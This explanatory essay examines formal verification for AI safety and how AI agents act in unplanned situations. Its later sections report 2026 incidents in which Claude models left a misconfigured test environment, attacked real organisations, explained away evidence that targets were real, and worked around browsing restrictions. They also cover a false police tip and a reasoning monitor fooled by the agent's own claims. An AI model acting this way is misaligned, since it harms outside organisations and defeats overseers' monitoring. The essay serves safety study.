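The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it won't. In the scheme E, S ⊢ R, E is the world model, S is whatever the AI system proposes to do, and R is the safety specification.

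Suppose an AI system plans a day's deliveries for the hospital robot. The world model covers the floors, the brakes and the movements of people, and the specification requires the chance of hitting someone to be below one in a million. The verifier approves a plan only if it can prove from the model that the plan meets this limit. Nobody needs to understand how the AI found the plan, but the verifier will reject safe plans that it can't prove safe.

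Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to descriptions proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier grades give strong guarantees, so the word "guaranteed" covers assurances of very different strength.

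### What the bound is worth if the model is wrong

Let h be the highest probability of harm that the verifier allows when the model holds, and m the probability that the model fails. The proof says nothing about what happens when the model fails, so a cautious engineer has to count every such case as harmful:

P(harm) ≤ (1 − m)h + m

If h is one in a million and m is one in a hundred, the result is about 1%. A better proof that lowered h to one in a billion would still leave it at about 1%. This is the strongest guarantee engineers can give, not a forecast, because a system outside its model does not always fail. On a floor with μ = 0.5, for example, the robot was outside its model but still stopped in time.

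A backup can lower this bound. Suppose a speed governor and a bumper prevent harm in 999 of every 1,000 cases where the model fails. The bound then falls to about 11 in a million, provided the backup doesn't rely on the same false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a backup, along with a monitor that looks for signs that the model is inaccurate. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so even a guaranteed system needs a monitor, though some critics have questioned this.

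The length of operation matters too. If the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the figures are:

| Period | Steps | Assured probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 54.6% |
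| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. But thirty one-day approvals still multiply to 7.5% unless engineers learn something about the model between approvals.

Someone must also justify the value of ε. By a standard statistical rule, about three million steps without a model failure would give 95% confidence that ε is no more than one in a million. At one step per second, that takes 35 days, and the result applies only while conditions stay the same. The proofs therefore still depend on testing the model, even though they were supposed to make up for the weakness of testing.

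### Does the difficulty just move into the model?

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds both value formal verification but doubt that it can give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dickson's first premise is that proofs apply to symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to put into symbols. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed.

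The reply is that a model can be true without being complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one of them. On a dry floor, the robot takes 0.34 s to stop from 2 m/s and travels 0.34 m. If nobody in the corridor moves faster than 1.5 m/s, a person can move at most 0.51 m towards it in that time. If the robot starts braking when they are 0.85 m apart, it will therefore stop before the person reaches it, whichever path they take, so the proof does not need to predict their path.

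This caution makes the robot less useful. To allow for someone running at 5 m/s, it would need a distance of 2.04 m. If the model set no limit on people's speed, no distance would be enough, and the robot could never leave its dock. A workable limit exists for people in corridors, but one is much harder to find for a financial market or an election.

Dickson next claims that the most serious threats are too complex to model. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

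Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals about DNA. The first is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. It only has to compare each order with a list. The second is an AI system that checks, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The critics' objection is convincing against the second proposal but doesn't affect the first. However, a list doesn't protect against a pathogen nobody has thought to put on it.

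Dickson also argues that nobody could collect the data such models need. One project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Again, the amount of data needed depends on the question. Predicting what a person will do next might require a map of their brain, but the robot only has to check that nobody is within 0.85 m.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing them into a model at least lets others challenge them. This is an advantage, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

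They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one way to succeed, while a safety model has to cover everything the system might do.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. Proofs have indeed become much easier to produce, as lean-zip shows. AI can also help write models, but it can leave a lot out, as Shih and colleagues found with their lists of deviations.

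### Proving several layers as one unit

Some modelling errors occur between layers inside the computer. Chlipala (2026) argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that engineers can catch these errors by verifying more of the system.

Suppose a program reads the 101st item of a 100-item list. Its programmers assume that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler's developers assume that no correct program would do this, so their compiler may do anything, including removing a later safety check. Each team can prove its part correct under its own definition of the language, and the combined system can still fail.

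If the teams instead prove one theorem about the program, the compiler and the processor together, they have to use the same definition. Either the program's proof will fail because the language doesn't guarantee a default value, or the compiler's proof will fail because the compiler doesn't provide one. An auditor then needs to trust only the top specification, which defines what the whole system does, and the bottom one, which describes what the hardware is built from. Any mistakes left in the specifications between them can't invalidate the main theorem.

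Chlipala and his collaborators have verified all the digital parts of an internet-controlled lightbulb with a single proof. A later project verified the software of a garage-door opener, including the cryptography that lets only the owner open the door.

This is a good answer to the worry that a larger system always has more specifications to get wrong, but it does not help with the specification at the bottom. If engineers extended the hospital robot's proof from the planner down to the brakes, they would still have to assume something about the floor. Chlipala acknowledges that existing proofs of this kind assume perfect knowledge of what lies beneath the lowest layer, while AI agents will have to cope with uncertainty and even hostile platforms.

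### What people can prove about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is far too large to verify usefully. Dalrymple and colleagues can partly avoid this problem by verifying what a system proposes to do instead of the network inside it. But if a network controls a machine directly, engineers have to verify the network or put a guard around it.

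The leading tools calculate limits on a network's output and divide the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1. One artificial neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. The true output never exceeds 1. If the tool limits each neuron separately, it gets at most 1 for each and at most 2 for the total, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The tool then considers negative and positive inputs separately. In each case one neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. With many neurons this can become very slow, because each one can double the number of cases.

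Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's flight is stable |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | It gives suitable turn advice in certain situations |
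| Two small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if colour values change by up to 1/255 of their range |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition also grew, from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026.

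The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, which had a last-minute bug, had 955. Vibecheck had none. But the organisers often don't know the right answer, so a false claim of proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

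Most of these properties concern small changes around known examples, and even those can be hard to guarantee. One network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value labelled 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, a tool could prove that the label stayed correct under every such change. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

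A proof about a network can also leave out much of the system around that network. One set of problems concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers collected rewordings of a sentence and found the smallest box that contained all their points. The tools then tried to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. A rewording that nobody collected may fall outside the box, where the proof would not apply. In the drone problem, another network trained to imitate the drone's motion is used to model it, so the proof is about the imitation.

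### From narrow controllers to general agents

The disagreement becomes clearer when one asks what a model would have to describe for each claim:

| Claim | What the model has to describe |
|---|---|
| An aircraft adviser never gives certain advice in certain situations | Five numbers about the aircraft |
| The hospital robot stops before anyone reaches it | The floor, the brakes, the sensor and people's top speed |
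| A DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list | The machine and the list |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | What anyone might do with any answer |

Existing tools can prove claims like the first, and engineers can make a good case for the second if they control the building. Nobody has a method for the last. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a method would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can yet reliably determine what a network "believes".

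A general agent can still produce things that people can verify one at a time, such as lean-zip. But verifying them does not show that the agent's other actions, such as sending an email or advising a patient, are safe.

Some supporters of formal verification would therefore restrict powerful AI to being a tool that only supplies solutions and proofs. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would be unstable because a user could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. A verifier between the AI and the robot could block unsafe actions, but only if people agreed to install one and keep it there.

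### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. The first goal of its Safeguarded AI programme was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its second goal was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies each action before approving it.

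Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors and now the programme's director, sets out a revised plan, dated May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. That makes Hatfield-Dodds's worry about tools harder to answer. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

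It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explained that ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of the abilities the specialised models were meant to provide.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, which suits formal methods better than most fields because people wrote the rules that software follows. In an earlier US programme, HACMS, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann hopes to move on to energy grids, transport and medical devices, where the models must also cover physical processes and people. These systems would combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, as in runtime assurance.

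The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come afterwards, so it is too early to judge the results. One of its open questions, similar to another of Dickson's objections, is how a buyer with a valid proof about a machine can know that it describes the machine in front of them. Cryptographic signatures could tie a proof to a piece of software, but hardware would also need protection against tampering.

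### Acting when the model runs out

Even with a good model, a system will eventually encounter something the model leaves out. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020), Marron, Limonad and colleagues argue that this is certain for any successful autonomous system. People will invent new objects after its release, use it in places its designers never considered, and attack it where it is least prepared. Several rare events may also happen at once.

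They recommend giving such systems abstract rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers then define separately, for each machine, what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a factory robot might stop completely.

A robot can also investigate what it doesn't recognize. If a large unknown object blocks its path, it can search for similar pictures online and push the object gently to find out whether it is an empty box. This may require an arm or sensors that its normal work doesn't, which is another form of redundancy. A system can also learn from what others do. If a self-driving car finds its lane empty and the next one full of queuing cars, it should probably join the queue, because its lane may be blocked ahead.

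Marron and colleagues drew up these principles from discussions and a student workshop, and report no tests. The principles can also conflict. Marron and colleagues describe drivers in Japan who escaped a tsunami in 2011 by turning round at once. A car that slowed down because it did not recognise the wave would have been in great danger. Engineers could prove that a robot always slows down when its monitor reports something unfamiliar, but not that the monitor will detect everything unfamiliar or that slowing down will always be the right response.

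## How do AI agents act in situations their developers did not plan for?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task. Its developers train it on examples and give it general guidance, but nobody specifies its behaviour case by case. An agent can improvise in a situation its developers did not plan for, whereas a conventional program usually stops or reports an error, as Erlang processes are designed to do.

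Suppose an agent books lifts for the hospital robot, and the booking system rejects a request because maintenance staff have reserved the lift. A conventional program would report the failure and leave the soup undelivered. The agent might book a different lift, which is what the hospital would want. Or it might find a password in a maintenance document and use it to cancel the reservation while someone is working in the shaft. Both responses use the same skill at getting round obstacles, so it is hard to train an agent to do the first without any risk that it will do the second.

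### Right on average, but not every time

An agent that improvises has to get simple things right when conditions vary a little. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the same five averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

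Much of that drop follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ of the time, or 89%. Under the same assumptions, an agent would complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time.

The best five models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so few of their mistakes seem to come from a complete lack of ability. Voting among several attempts should remove many of these mistakes, unless a model keeps failing on the same variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that misreads a screenshot therefore can't rely on longer reasoning to correct the error.

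The designers picked questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores probably understate the models' reliability on ordinary questions. The exam also doesn't measure what an agent does after something goes wrong. The best evidence on that comes from a series of accidents in 2026.

### A simulation connected to the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. A second Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds a fourth.

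In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the internet open. The prompts also did not list which systems belonged to the exercise. In seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models went on to attack real targets:

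| Model | What it entered | What it made of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Systems of outside organisations, after it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database, after 15 outside systems had installed a harmful package it published | Called the internet a simulation |
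| Internal research model | Systems near its intended target on the network | Called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

The false assumption was that everything Claude could reach was fictional. As long as that was true, an attack could hurt nobody. Three protections depended on it. The isolation was meant to keep the models away from real systems. The prompt gave them a reason to think that any victim was imaginary. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that come with its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and expected the isolation to make that safe. One misconfiguration therefore defeated all three, a common-mode failure. It also resembles the Titanic effect, since Anthropic removed one barrier because it was confident in another.

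Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the exercise began, or monitoring the logs as it ran, would have exposed the problem sooner.

### Evidence that the models explained away

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The experiments on introspection also give reason to distrust such statements. Anthropic now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

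Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could have recognized which results were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the result as real for only 1% of its actions. It had attributed the result to the simulation for 72% and had not addressed the question for the rest.

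This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original could continue its work. The copies also had not read in a prompt that there was no internet. Someone with good reason to trust such a prompt should discount a single sign that it is wrong.

But many such signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 999 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each new sign is twice as likely if the internet is real. One sign reduces the odds to about 500 to 1. Ten independent signs shift them by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the internet slightly more likely to be real than simulated. The signs in the actual run were not independent, because a good simulation would imitate many of them together, but there were far more than ten. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test.

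Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge the possibility of real harm as the evidence grew. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly after it had committed itself to publishing the package, but this fell to roughly 15% within about 200 further actions. Mythos 5 rejected true warnings because it relied on what its prompt had told it, unlike the officers at Thule, who used what they knew about the world to reject a false one.

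The internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and still got the answer wrong. When Anthropic replayed this stage of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but wrongly assumed that it was a legitimate target, because the model could reach the company and the name matched. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

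### Changing the situation in mid-task

The replays also show how agents respond when their surroundings or instructions change in the middle of a task. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original records, altered what they saw or were told, and counted how often they carried on:

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Admitted more often that it might be real, but acted much as before |
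| A plain statement that the system was real | Mythos 5 | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| A reminder to use only the systems named in the task | Mythos 5 | Stopped at once in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 40% |
| Permission to end the task if the test environment had failed | Internal research model | Ended the task in every replay, within four turns of the point where it lost its target |

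The first row is the most worrying. At one point in the run, Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without added evidence and about 88% with it. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays either way. In terms of the metacognitive loop, the model noted the anomaly but did not use it to guide its response.

An instruction can quickly become less effective. After only three turns of the model's own activity, the same reminder stopped it less than half as often. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth. Operators could repeat a reminder before every risky action, but an instruction given once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

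Permission to give up worked best, at least for the internal research model. Like Anderson and colleagues' general strategies, it can be used by an agent that doesn't know what has broken. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no such option and attacked real systems after it failed to abort. The permission was less effective when the research model received it later, while considering whether the internet was real. In that case, the model ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

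In the original run, that model stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. The replays suggest that this was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If its chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, it would have had an even chance of continuing for another 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

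All these figures come from runs that had already gone wrong, and in many of the replays another Claude model simulated the responses of the surrounding systems. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Months before anyone noticed

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began looking. Neither of the two affected organisations it was able to reach had noticed anything. That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. The missed runs included the fourth incident, which happened in January and was not discovered until August.

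Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Nearly all the flagged records were harmless, as expected when real problems are so rare, but a model can read millions of records, which people could not do.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that the internet was simulated as true. This is another common-mode failure, since the monitor relied on the agent's own account to check the agent. The hospital robot's guards would have the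 same weakness if they took their distance readings from the planner.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later changes, including a classifier that blocks a dangerous action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams reassigned to this work had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Anthropic also set requirements for outside test builders and gave METR, which evaluates AI, wide access for an independent investigation.

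In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. The result may partly measure how well they recognise a test.

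### A form that no rule mentioned

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, most of them from ordinary work on the web. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and worked around limits on its own browsing tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of the term as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given.

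One case shows how an agent's list of prohibited actions can be incomplete. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Haiku reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page did not describe a suspect.

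The website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks after Haiku sent it. Anthropic said it was modifying its training. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

It is unclear how common such actions are. The October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million.

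### Rules or judgement?

Developers of AI agents face their own version of the dispute over specifications. They can give a model explicit rules, which are predictable but may leave gaps like the one Haiku encountered. Or they can teach it general principles and rely on its judgement, which can cover new situations but is harder to predict and check.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally favours judgement over strict rules. It accepts that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But it says that rules do not cover every situation, and that following one rigidly can do harm where it no longer serves its purpose. It therefore explains the reasons behind most of its guidance. It absolutely prohibits only a few actions, such as helping someone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, where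 a mistake would be catastrophic.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on structure. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It also marks which provisions developers and users may change. Under versions from late 2025, an agent should work within an agreed scope that covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, the resources it may use and when it should check back with a person. The difference between the two documents is one of emphasis, since the Model Spec also asks models to consider the intention behind an instruction.

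The cybersecurity incidents strengthen the case only for rules that a model can follow even when it is mistaken about its situation. Mythos 5 seemed to accept that it should not attack real organisations, but it went ahead because it had decided that they were simulated. A rule against contacting any system not named in the task would apply whether or not the model believed the system was real. A simple program outside the model could also enforce it, as a shield does for the hospital robot. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

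The October cases are a better argument for judgement. A general principle against misleading people in ways that could hurt them would cover a police tip form, an emergency call and a witness statement without naming any of them. According to a Korean summary of the October report on the forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic's own view is that clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. Yet the false tip was also a failure of judgement. Haiku's instructions forbade it to submit anything destructive, and a model with good judgement would have counted an invented lead in a murder case as destructive.

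Developers could combine rules with judgement by letting an agent use its judgement to refuse actions that the rules allow, but not to take actions that they forbid. This would suit an agent that can stop safely, unlike Sussman's damaged aircraft, and the replays suggest that some models will stop if they have a safe way to do so.

### Which kind of guidance carries over to new situations?

The most direct comparison is *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on feedback from other models, which judged answers against written principles. One version included principles that targeted particular problems, such as a stated desire for power. Another used a single principle, which was roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised well from this single principle and did not express power-seeking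 motives, even though the principle did not mention them. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms. The study tested what models said in conversation, so it is weaker evidence about agents that use tools.

Explicit rules can also carry over to inputs that training did not cover. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. The models applied the rules to requests in other languages and in encoded text, even when the training included neither. However, these were familiar kinds of request in a new form rather than a new kind of situation.

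Anthropic later found that teaching the principles behind good behaviour worked better than demonstrating correct actions alone, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*. The training material included documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The comparison was with demonstrations, so explicit rules with reasons attached might have done as well.

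Anthropic also found that training on a wider range of alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test outside that training. This may partly explain the improvement in its newest models, although the company could not trace the bias in Mythos 5 to a single cause.

A good test result does not show how a model will act in other situations. Haiku 4.5, which had the perfect evaluation score, also sent the false tip to the police. Before the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its limits.
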